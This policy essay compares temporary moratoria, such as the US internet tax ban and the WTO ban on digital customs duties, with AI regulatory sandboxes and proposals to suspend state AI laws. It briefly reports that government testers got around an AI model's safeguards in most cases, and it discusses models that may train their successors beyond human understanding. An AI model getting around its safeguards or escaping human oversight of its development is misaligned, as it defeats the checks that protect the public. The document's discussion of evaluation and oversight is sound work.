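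However, the internet flourished in the taxing states too, so its growth is weak evidence that the ban worked. The economic argument for the ban had also weakened. Each new person online benefits everyone who might email or trade with them, which can justify a subsidy, but some economists argued that this benefit shrinks once most people are connected. By 2016, most of the tax savings went to households that would have bought access anyway. Phone companies could also complain that customers paid tax on an ordinary call but not on a free call over the internet.

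If Congress thought these costs were worth bearing, it could have said so and cited GAO's findings. The permanent ban does poorly on the test of whether the final decision cites evidence, even if it was good policy. It also removed the comparison group, because no state has been able to tax internet access since July 2020, so nobody can measure what such a tax would do now. Tax lawyers still disagree about whether the country needs the law.

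### Sales tax took another route

The larger dispute on the commission was about how to collect ordinary sales tax from online sellers in other states. The obstacle was *Quill v. North Dakota*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision, though people often blamed the moratorium for the untaxed sales. Under *Quill*, a state could make a seller collect its tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. The Court was concerned about burdening mail-order firms with learning the rules of every state and town.

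Leavitt and at least seven other members on the losing side of the commission proposed that states simplify their sales taxes in return for the right to collect them from remote sellers. States would adopt common definitions, a single place to register, simpler returns and approved software, and would exempt small sellers. Leavitt wanted Congress to authorise an agreement between the states on these terms.

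Congress never passed such a law, but the states went ahead with what became the Streamlined Sales Tax project. More than 20 of them adopted its common agreement. They were free to try a new system because the moratorium did not cover ordinary sales tax.

In June 2018 the Supreme Court overturned *Quill* by five votes to four in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. South Dakota's law applied only to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in the state, and was not retroactive. The Court mentioned both features in the law's favour, along with South Dakota's membership of the streamlined agreement, which gave sellers uniform definitions and state-funded software. The Court cited estimates that states lost between $8 billion and $33 billion a year under *Quill*.

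The commission deserves some credit for this result, since it gave the minority a reason to work out the plan. The learning then came from states that spent more than a decade writing, using and correcting rules. If Congress had barred states from changing how they taxed online sales, South Dakota would have had no simplified system to show the Court.

### The WTO's ban on digital customs duties

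In May 1998, a few months before Congress passed its tax ban, members of the WTO agreed to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". This agreement was also temporary, and ministers had to renew it at their conferences, held about every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the renewal process.

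The WTO also set up a work programme that September. Four of its bodies were to study how electronic commerce fitted the rules on goods, services, intellectual property and development, with the General Council overseeing them. From the start, their tasks included the most important question, the financial implications for developing countries.

The moratorium lapsed after the failed conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003, because members could not agree on other matters. They renewed it retroactively in 2001 and again by a decision in 2004, and, as in the United States, nobody treated either lapse as final.

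Renewal became harder as trade moved online. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka threatened to block it. Members then set the first fixed end date, 31 March 2024, but still allowed for a further extension. In 2024 they agreed that the moratorium would end on 31 March 2026 or at the next conference, whichever came first, and left out any mention of renewal.

After 28 years, members had still not defined "electronic transmissions" and disagreed about what they had promised. Some governments believed the ban covered only the signal that carries a downloaded film, while others believed it also covered the film. Under a third interpretation, the ban covered products that used to arrive as physical goods, such as books and music, but not online services.

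This makes it almost impossible to agree on how much revenue the ban cost. Suppose a country imports $1 billion of digital products and services a year and would charge a duty of 10%. If the ban covers everything, the country gives up at most $100 million. If it covers only books, films, music, games and software, and these make up a fifth of those imports, the figure is $20 million. If it covers only the signal, the country gives up almost nothing.

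In a 2019 study for the UN's trade and development agency, Rashmi Banga estimated that developing countries could be losing about $10 billion a year. Other economists, using different assumptions, expected duties to raise much less and thought the harm to consumers and businesses would outweigh the revenue. They also argued that governments could raise the money more efficiently with consumption taxes. Many developing countries reply that their tax systems are weak, and that they need duties to protect young digital firms from large foreign ones.

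No member has tested these predictions. Indonesia created a tariff category for software and other digital goods in 2018 but set the duty at zero. With the American tax ban, researchers could at least study revenue and internet use in the states it didn't cover. Under the WTO's ban, every member had the same policy, so economists had to rely on models.

The ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States had first wanted a permanent ban and then proposed one lasting until the end of 2030, with a review after four years. Brazil would accept only about two years. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says that 164 members had agreed to the longer extension and that Brazil and Turkey blocked it. The conference ended without a deal, and the moratorium expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's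 *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

The outcomes differed mainly because of the voting rules. The WTO decides by consensus, so one or two members can stop a renewal that almost everyone else wants, while supporters in Congress needed only a majority for a spending bill that had to pass anyway. The consensus rule made expiry a real threat, but it also let governments use renewal as leverage in other negotiations. In the end, members argued about the length of the extension and left the definition unsettled.

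Some governments have since restored the ban among themselves. Sixty-seven members are implementing an agreement on electronic commerce that includes a permanent ban covering both the signal and its content. In a separate statement, a group that had 23 members by May promised not to charge each other duties from 8 May 2026. The first agreement's legal status is in dispute. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that at a meeting in October the United States objected to the WTO's director-general acting as the agreement's official keeper, and the European Union defended her. The meeting ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium.

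Countries outside these groups can now charge duties unless another trade agreement prevents it. Jose does not expect many to start soon, because customs officials would have to work out when a download enters the country, what it is worth and where it came from. If a country tries, it will produce the first real figures on how much revenue such duties raise and how they affect trade.

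## What AI sandboxes have produced so far

In an AI sandbox, a regulator supervises each test and can record what it finds. No regulator had the job of collecting evidence about the temporary American ban on internet taxes, so sandboxes should do better. So far they have produced some useful guidance and a few detailed case reports, but little public data on how often the tested products go wrong.

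### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or rates borrowers. It also requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which several countries can share. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a company and the authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. Testing may take place in real-world conditions. The authority advises the company on the rules and can stop the test if it finds a significant risk that the company cannot reduce.

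These sandboxes relax very few rules. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) notes that most participants must still obey all the usual laws. They also remain liable for harm to other people. If they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, they cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. That protection matters little for now, because the first high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

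The act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" as one of the sandboxes' five objectives, and authorities are supposed to record it in two kinds of report. When a company leaves a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can use this report as evidence that its product complies. The authority must also send the AI Office and the AI Board, both EU bodies, an annual report covering incidents, lessons and any changes to the act that it recommends.

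The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, can see a company's exit report only if the company agrees, and the public can see it only if the authority agrees too. A company whose product did badly has good reason to refuse, so the reports that circulate will probably be too favourable. Authorities must publish their annual reports, or at least abstracts of them, but Article 57 does not specifically require exposure data, such as the number of people or decisions each test covered.

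Most of these reports will also come late. Countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, but an amending law of July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The rules for systems such as hiring software apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. A country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will have four months before the first set of rules applies. Its first annual report will be due around August 2028, when all the high-risk rules will be in force.

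The EU can still change the rules afterwards, as it did in 2026. The research service attributes that revision to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, problems that could be noticed without a sandbox.

The Commission also has to write common rules for the sandboxes. *Article 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these rules to give applicants a decision within three months, let small companies take part free apart from exceptional costs, and make every country recognise participation in another country's sandbox. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 but had still not adopted the rules when Marcelin (2026) reviewed progress in *AI regulatory sandboxes* in April 2026, so countries were designing their schemes without them.

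### Spain and Norway

Spain started early. It accepted 12 of the 44 applications for its pilot and began testing in April 2025, Ahern reports. All 12 projects involved high-risk systems, among them a credit-rating tool, a facial recognition system and software that matches freelancers with work. Officials chose a varied group to learn about as many sectors as possible. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency published guidelines on complying with the AI Act, and Marcelin credits them to experience in the pilot.

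This is a real result, and it helped that the high-risk duties were not yet in force, because the companies were trying out future rules instead of escaping existing ones. The four British stablecoin firms did something similar. However, Spain has promised to keep participants' business secrets and the data they supply permanently confidential. Outsiders can read the guidelines, but they will struggle to tell which advice came from the tests and which from lawyers reading the act. The 12 products were also very different, so their results are hard to combine, as in the FCA's sandbox.

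Norway's data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021. It cannot exempt anyone from privacy law. Its staff work with each project for several months and then publish a report. In an early case, the national welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The authority concluded that the agency could probably use such predictions to help its staff handle cases, but that the law did not clearly allow it to train the model on past claimants' records.

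The Norwegian report used legal analysis, without a live test or a waiver, to identify a specific gap in the law that legislators could then decide whether to close. It therefore supports the case for innovation offices at least as strongly as the case for sandboxes.

### Britain and Singapore

The British medicines regulator opened its AI Airlock in 2024 for AI products that count as medical devices. The pilot dealt with problems that the existing device rules handle poorly, such as how to detect invented statements in AI-written summaries of X-ray reports, and how to notice when a product becomes less accurate after a hospital installs it. The regulator published its findings in 2025, the same year it set up a national commission that could use them in advising on new rules for AI in healthcare. By the end of that year, the Airlock had produced evidence for a future rule but had not yet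 led to one.

The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, a scheme separate from its sandbox. Firms get advice from FCA staff and a technical partner as they introduce AI products, and the FCA waives none of its rules. It announced the first participants in December 2025. Public information at that stage covered the scheme's plans and participants, but not how the products had performed.

Officials in Singapore wanted to learn how to test AI products, so in 2025 they paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. According to the published findings, ready-made test data seldom suited the product, testers often had to examine the steps before the final answer, and people had to check the AI models that graded other models' output. Officials used these lessons in draft guidance on testing and turned the pilot into a standing sandbox.

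Singapore had no general AI law to suspend, so none of this depended on regulatory relief. Its findings are also more useful abroad than most, because a regulator can use advice on test data without having the same products or laws. The findings provide much less information about how safe the 17 products were.

### Utah's agreements

Utah has gone furthest among American states. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in July 2024 and runs the Learning Lab, according to Government Technology. A company in this programme can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which temporarily softens the consequences of breaking named laws, for example by reducing fines or giving the company time to correct a breach before being penalised. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two early agreements, one with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can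 offer teenagers and one with Dentacor for a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

Utah has changed one law in this area. The office studied mental health chatbots, and in March 2025 the state passed an act that restricts advertising in them and the sale of users' data. The office was only eight months old at the time, so long-term results from ElizaChat's users cannot have prompted the act. The office learned mostly from research and consultation, which it could have done without any agreement.

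In January 2026, Utah let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, if a licensed provider had already prescribed the medicine. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the company had given regulators a comparison of 500 urgent care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched that of human clinicians 99.2% of the time.

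The AI and the clinician differed in the other four cases. The comparison does not show which was right in those four, or whether both were wrong in some of the 496 where they agreed. It also concerns a different task from renewing prescriptions. Urgent care patients have a new complaint, while the main danger in a renewal is that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient, such as the patient's kidney function or other prescriptions.

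In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot, complaining among other things that it had heard about the agreement too late. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Two weeks later, with the pilot still running, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which analyzed whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

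The dispute did some good by making the office examine an important safety question in public. But the office could have consulted the board before the first patient used the service. Utah already had people who knew how renewals go wrong, and most of them felt left out of the decision.

The agreement lasts 12 months, so its first term ends in early January 2027. To judge whether it should be extended, the public would need to know how many renewals the AI issued and refused, how often physicians disagreed with it, and what happened to the patients. In the first months, the state mostly published material about the pilot's terms and the argument over them. The best-known performance figure came from the company and predates the launch.

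A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months and requires them to report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The agency in charge reports to the legislature each year. These requirements should produce better evidence than a pilot whose results become public only if someone chooses to release them.

### One hundred acne patients, then five hundred

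In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue new prescriptions. The AI, run by Nolla Health, treats acne and can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

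The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the launch, and the parties can extend it. Nolla must obey every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify, and a patient who suffers physical harm can generally still sue. The state also says it is not endorsing the product.

Acne is a sensible place to start, because a poor choice of cream seldom does lasting harm. The staged review is also sensible, because while the AI is least proven, physicians can catch its errors before they reach patients. How much the state can conclude at each stage depends on what it wants to know. The table gives the highest error rate consistent with a record with no errors, at 95% confidence, using the same reasoning as the rule of three. The last column is based on the assumption that one patient in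 50 has a condition that looks like acne but needs different treatment.

| Patients reviewed, no errors found | Errors in all prescriptions | The same, if reviewers miss half the errors | Errors among patients with the lookalike condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 26% |

If the AI made no errors with its first 100 patients, that would rule out frequent errors, but not an error rate of one in 50 prescriptions. An AI that errs once in 100 prescriptions has a 37% chance of getting through this stage without an error. Five hundred cases without an error are much more reassuring about ordinary patients.

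The results are not very reassuring about unusual patients. Only about ten of the 500 patients would have the lookalike condition, and an AI that misjudged one in ten such patients would have a 35% chance of getting all ten right by luck. The state could learn far more about this danger by testing the AI on 300 stored cases of similar-looking conditions, which would require no new patients. Both methods are unlikely to detect rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 has a severe reaction, there is only a 5% chance that any of the first 500 will.

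These calculations also assume that the physicians would recognise an error. If they see only what the patient sent to the AI, they cannot notice what the patient left out. They may also tend to approve a reasonable suggestion that they would not have made themselves. Nolla could reduce this problem by having physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. It could also mix in prescriptions written by doctors, without telling the reviewers which were which. The state would then know whether the AI made errors more or less often than doctors, which matters more than whether its error rate is below 0.6%.

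Some errors are likely, so the state also needs to know what it will do about them. Three mistakes in 500 prescriptions would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.5%. That might be acceptable if each patient got a slightly weak cream, but not if all three were pregnant and got one that could harm the baby. A threshold based only on the number of patients affected would not distinguish between these cases.

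The weekly samples are meant instead to detect changes. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20, and a software update causes errors in 2% of cases. The first week's sample has a 33% chance of including an error. Over four weeks the chance rises to 80%, but by then about 16 patients have received a wrong prescription. Temporarily returning to full review after each major update would find the problem sooner.

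### Staff, tools and access

Running a sandbox well takes people who understand both the law and the technology. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to combine the two. An engineer asked to assess whether a system is robust will look for a benchmark and a score, while a lawyer reading the same requirement in the AI Act will think about legal duties and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's work, and for many properties, including bias and accuracy, experts have not agreed on what score is good enough.

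*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research institute in Luxembourg, divides a company's path through a sandbox into 29 activities and distinguishes two versions of the scheme, which have different staffing needs. In the basic version, the authority gives legal guidance based on test results the company already has, which it can do alone. The extended version adds tests of the system's accuracy, bias and security, so the authority has to hire technical experts or pay outside ones.

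A country short of money will be tempted to offer only the basic version of a sandbox. Companies may be happy with that, but the authority will then depend on the companies' own tests for most of what it knows about their products. The AI Act requires governments to provide "sufficient resources" for their sandboxes but sets no minimum. Marcelin warns that capacity could differ widely between countries, and that companies might pick the least demanding sandbox.

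Access to the underlying model is a further problem. Many start-ups build products on a large model made by another company. A start-up with a hiring tool can show the authority its own software and results, but it usually cannot show how the other company trained the model or what changed in the latest version. The EU's AI Office may open its own sandbox for some systems whose maker also built the model. These companies could answer such questions, but most are large firms that can afford to comply without a sandbox.

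Ahern expects that well-resourced companies may stay away from sandboxes. A sandbox cannot certify a product, whereas a company that follows an official technical standard is presumed to comply. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets to an authority that deals with their competitors, or showing it how far they are from complying. These worries will tend to keep out both the strongest companies and some of the weakest. However, the standards are late, and only one had appeared by October 2026, which gives companies more reason to use a sandbox in the meantime.

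### Passing on the results

Even when a test is well run, only one authority learns from it unless someone shares the results. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, describe how the results should spread under the AI Act. Companies adjust their products and produce evidence. National authorities, standards bodies, the AI Board and the AI Office combine evidence from many companies. The Commission can then use it to revise the detailed rules or propose changes to the act. The bodies that combine the evidence matter most, because one company's experience is rarely enough to prompt a change.

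They also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because engineers and regulators have to work out together what a vague requirement means in practice. This is partly right, since a detailed rule written too early could fix the wrong test in law. But the uncertainty also means legal fees and delays for small companies. It is worthwhile only if someone writes down the answers and later companies can read them, which is harder because exit reports are confidential.

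These three papers are plans for how regulators could learn from AI sandboxes. They provide hardly any evidence that regulators have done so, and the *MARLA* paper cites Allen's finding that fintech sandboxes did little to improve regulation more widely. Buscemi and colleagues sensibly conclude from that record that regulators should set objectives beforehand, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms and have a definite way to get findings to the people who write rules. One of the paper's contributors works at the AI Office, so the advice is likely to reach that office.

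On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The principles cover how to collect and analyse results, when to stop an experiment, and how to share experience while protecting confidential information. Countries do not have to follow them, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's original proposal as a quiet way to simplify regulation from below and build a shared culture of innovation.

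### Expertise without a waiver

The British government sought technical expertise more directly by creating what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. It hired researchers who could test the most capable AI models and provided £100 million in initial funding. The institute neither regulates companies nor waives rules for them. Companies voluntarily give it access to their models, sometimes before release.

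The institute has published results that a regulator could use. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart reported on tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. Testers could get around the safeguards in most cases. The institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a national authority with a small budget does not have to build everything itself.

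This shows that a government can acquire much of the capacity it needs without relaxing any law. The institute had advantages that a typical sandbox lacks, including a large budget and the attention of the leading companies. But companies can withdraw the access they gave voluntarily, and the institute cannot order them to fix what it finds.

Laboratory tests also cannot replace every trial. The institute can measure whether a model will help someone write malicious code, but not whether acne patients will tell an AI about their other medicines, or whether a recruiter will overrule a hiring tool's bad recommendation. To find that out, someone has to watch people use the product. In Utah, doing so required permission to depart from prescribing rules, but studying a hiring tool that is already legal may require only an employer willing to share its records.

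## Proposals to suspend AI laws, and to pause AI development

A regulator can stop a company's test in an AI sandbox. Under a moratorium on AI laws, companies would carry on without applying for permission, and nobody would have to write a report when the moratorium ended. American legislators have proposed several such moratoria since 2024, and supporters have often described them as time to learn. By contrast, some AI developers now want a temporary stop to one of the riskiest uses of their own models.

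### From an essay to the House of Representatives

In May 2024, Adam Thierer proposed an AI learning period in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He counted more than 700 state and federal AI proposals. He wanted Congress to block any new general AI regulator, licensing schemes, open-ended liability for algorithms, and state laws that interfered with a national market. States would have kept some of their traditional powers, such as those over schools, insurance and policing. Thierer (2024) presented the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June.

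He also wanted federal agencies to review their existing rules and identify those that already covered AI and those that overregulated it. This review is the closest the proposal comes to a study, but it would have produced a list of rules, and agencies would not have had to find out how AI products were performing or whom they harmed.

In April 2025 Thierer told a House committee that Congress would do best to displace state AI laws that impeded interstate commerce. He doubted that Congress could agree on a national framework, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative, since legislators could bar state rules without deciding what should replace them. They would face the same disagreement when the moratorium ended.

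On 22 May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that included a ten-year bar on state and local AI regulation (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). Thierer had wanted to limit new federal rules too, and had proposed exceptions for schools, insurance and policing that the House left out.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can strike provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the direct bar with a provision that would deny federal broadband subsidies to states that regulated AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025).

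The Senate version would have been better for learning, though probably by accident. Some states might have refused the money and kept their laws, and researchers could have compared them with the rest, as they did with the states that continued to tax internet access. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the states that refused would have been the richest or the most attached to their laws.

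At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety, but Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

### The 2025 provision, clause by clause

The first clauses of the House proposal would have given the Commerce Department $500 million. The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reprints the permitted uses, which were to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models to work more efficiently, and improve the department's cybersecurity. The department would have learned something about buying software, but none of these uses involved studying AI's effects on the public.

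For ten years, the bar would have stopped state and local governments from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws. If the bar had become law with the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025, those laws would have become enforceable in July 2035 unless Congress extended the bar. This default at expiry was stricter than the one in commercial spaceflight, where the regulator will have to start writing rules after its moratorium ends. But the states would then have been enforcing laws they had never tried out, some of them more than ten years old.

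Third, the provision made exceptions. The R Street Institute's guide to it, by Kevin Frazier and Thierer, explains that a state could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies use AI, as well as general laws that treated AI like comparable systems. A state could therefore punish a lender for discriminating, whatever software the lender used, but could not require only lenders with AI to test their software for discrimination.

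The proposal defined an "AI system" broadly, as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that used AI even in part. That would cover a spam filter as well as a program that diagnoses cancer. The proposal did not define "regulating", so the courts would have had to decide what the bar covered. It might well have covered California's reporting rules for driverless cars, because those rules do not apply to cars with human drivers.

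Nothing in these clauses required anyone to collect data, report incidents, study the results or decide what should happen in 2035.

The bar would also have stopped states from collecting some evidence they were about to gather. Frazier and Thierer cite two bills, in New York and Illinois, as examples of laws it would prevent. Both would have required AI developers to file reports and undergo regular outside audits. They also mention state rules that would require AI companies, but no others, to assess the impact of their products. These may be expensive ways to gather information, but Congress would have blocked them without providing a cheaper one.

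Federal agencies could have filled the gap, because the House provision did not limit their powers. The highway safety regulator, for example, could have continued to demand crash reports. But no federal agency had a general duty to monitor AI in hiring, housing or schools, and the provision did not create one.

### The case for a moratorium

Thierer's strongest argument concerns conflicting laws. State legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. Most bills never pass, so the count exaggerates the problem, but the bills did conflict. They defined "developer" and "deployer" differently, and many even differed in how they defined "artificial intelligence".

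Conflicting rules hurt small companies most. Suppose an audit for one state costs $100,000 a year and ten states each demand a different one. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on audits, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.002%. If all ten states accepted the same audit, the start-up would spend 2%. States could achieve much of this saving by coordinating their laws, and in a 2024 essay Thierer suggests agreements between states as a fallback.

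Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state AI law in 2024. But a year later he backed suspending state AI laws for several years so that Congress could write a national law, according to the think tank AEI.

The other main argument is that legislators don't yet know enough. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* points out that AI is a collection of different methods, so a law about "AI" is likely to cover harmless products or miss new ones. The centre wants time for an "evidence-based national framework" to emerge. Its objection to broad categories is sound, but it applies equally to the House provision, which would have suspended laws on both spam filters and cancer diagnosis.

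### The case against

Opponents replied that state laws are experiments. The law professor Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that the bar would have stopped these experiments for a decade without putting federal oversight in their place. He gives the example of Portland, Oregon, which restricts businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Researchers could compare Portland with similar cities to find out whether its shops suffer more theft, or whether fewer people are wrongly accused. They could not make that comparison if no city were allowed to have such a law.

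The GW Regulatory Studies Center also credits state laws with giving policymakers early models to work from. In the regulatory experiments that Bischoff and colleagues studied, trials of new rules produced scientific knowledge far more often than exemptions did, which supports this view.

However, a state law produces knowledge only if someone studies its effects, and legislatures rarely pay for this. If 20 states pass 20 different laws in the same year, researchers will also struggle to tell which provision made a difference. California's regulator learned from its driverless-car rules, but it had annual data from permit holders and staff who eventually noticed that some of the data were useless. Most state AI laws come with no similar reporting or staff to review it.

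The other common complaint was that the moratorium was too broad. Branch's *Stop AI Preemption*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that it would suspend laws already in force, including protections against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. More than 140 organisations signed an open letter against the moratorium. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* accepted that there was a case for a moratorium, but only for a much narrower one.

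The general laws that would have stayed in force, which supporters could point to, work best when victims know what happened to them. A job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved, and a state law requiring employers to disclose this would have been an AI-specific rule.

### How well the precedents fit

Thierer's main precedents are the 1998 ban on certain internet taxes and the 2004 limits on spaceflight safety rules. Congress extended each eight times, so a ten-year bar could easily have lasted longer.

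| | Internet taxes (1998) | Human spaceflight (2004) | State AI laws (2025 House text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Taxes on internet access, and multiple or discriminatory taxes on online sales | Most federal rules to protect people on board | Nearly all state and local rules specific to AI |
| First term | 3 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Law that remained | Ordinary sales, income and property taxes | Protection of people on the ground; informed consent; rules in response to serious accidents and near misses | General state law and all federal law |
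| Speed of change | Congress updated a key definition after six years | No American company flew anyone to space between 2005 and 2017 | ChatGPT was two and a half years old when the House voted |

The tax ban is a poor match in scope for a bar on AI laws. If the tax ban was a mistake, states lost some revenue and could tax something else. A mistaken bar on AI laws could leave people without a job, a loan or proper medical care. The spaceflight limits concern physical danger, but they affect a small number of passengers who sign a form listing the risks, whereas most people assessed by AI systems have given no such consent.

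The proposed bar on AI laws would have left more law in place than the moratorium on spaceflight rules. Federal agencies could still have acted, and nobody would have had to waive the right to sue, as space passengers must.

The ban's length is its hardest feature to defend. Eight years was too short for spaceflight because hardly anyone flew, whereas millions of people may use a new AI product within weeks. ChatGPT had existed for four years on 30 November 2026, and the ban would have lasted ten. Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed rules that will soon be out of date, but a ten-year ban on rules can go out of date too.

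Frazier and Thierer also cite federal laws on airlines, trucking, banks and medicines. These laws show that national rules can help a national market, but they aren't learning periods. A federal regulator sets standards for medicines, and the airline law ended state control of fares and routes while the FAA continued to regulate safety. Thierer's own account of telecommunications is discouraging, because he complains that the federal regulator has mostly ignored Congress's 1996 instruction to hold back from regulating in certain cases.

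### Orders, drafts and an accord

After the Senate vote, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. The order also tied some broadband money to states' AI policies, but it could not suspend a state law by itself. The review of state laws was another search for burdens, and officials did not have to find out whether the laws had prevented any harm.

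The most detailed attempt in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into law.

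This is a much better learning period than the 2025 text offered. If the audits started promptly, each company would undergo six in three years, so auditors could see how its risks changed from one model to the next. The audits would also cover model development, which is what states would be barred from regulating. Under this wording, states could probably still regulate how employers or landlords use AI, although courts would have to decide where development ends and use begins. Audits of four developers would reveal little about those uses, so it makes sense to leave them to the states.

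House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different combination that Senate negotiators were working on in September. AI companies would owe the public a duty of care, the federal government could block unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws. The power to block models matters for learning because it would let an agency act on a serious problem it finds. A duty of care produces evidence more slowly, mostly through lawsuits after someone has been hurt.

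These were two of many. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). But PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry. On 29 September, the leading AI companies met at the White House and signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Congress had still passed no new AI law by 2 December, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

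Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) discusses a federal "floor, not a ceiling", meaning national minimum rules that states could add to. States could then keep experimenting, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

### A wait before one model helps build the next

While Congress debated whether to suspend AI laws, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies and the maker of the Claude models, asked it to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, set out what legislation might contain. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible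 and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Amodei's most original proposal concerns AI models that help build better AI models. Developers have for years used AI for tasks such as writing code that filters training data. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to design and train their successors without any human understanding the process, with each generation speeding up the next. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

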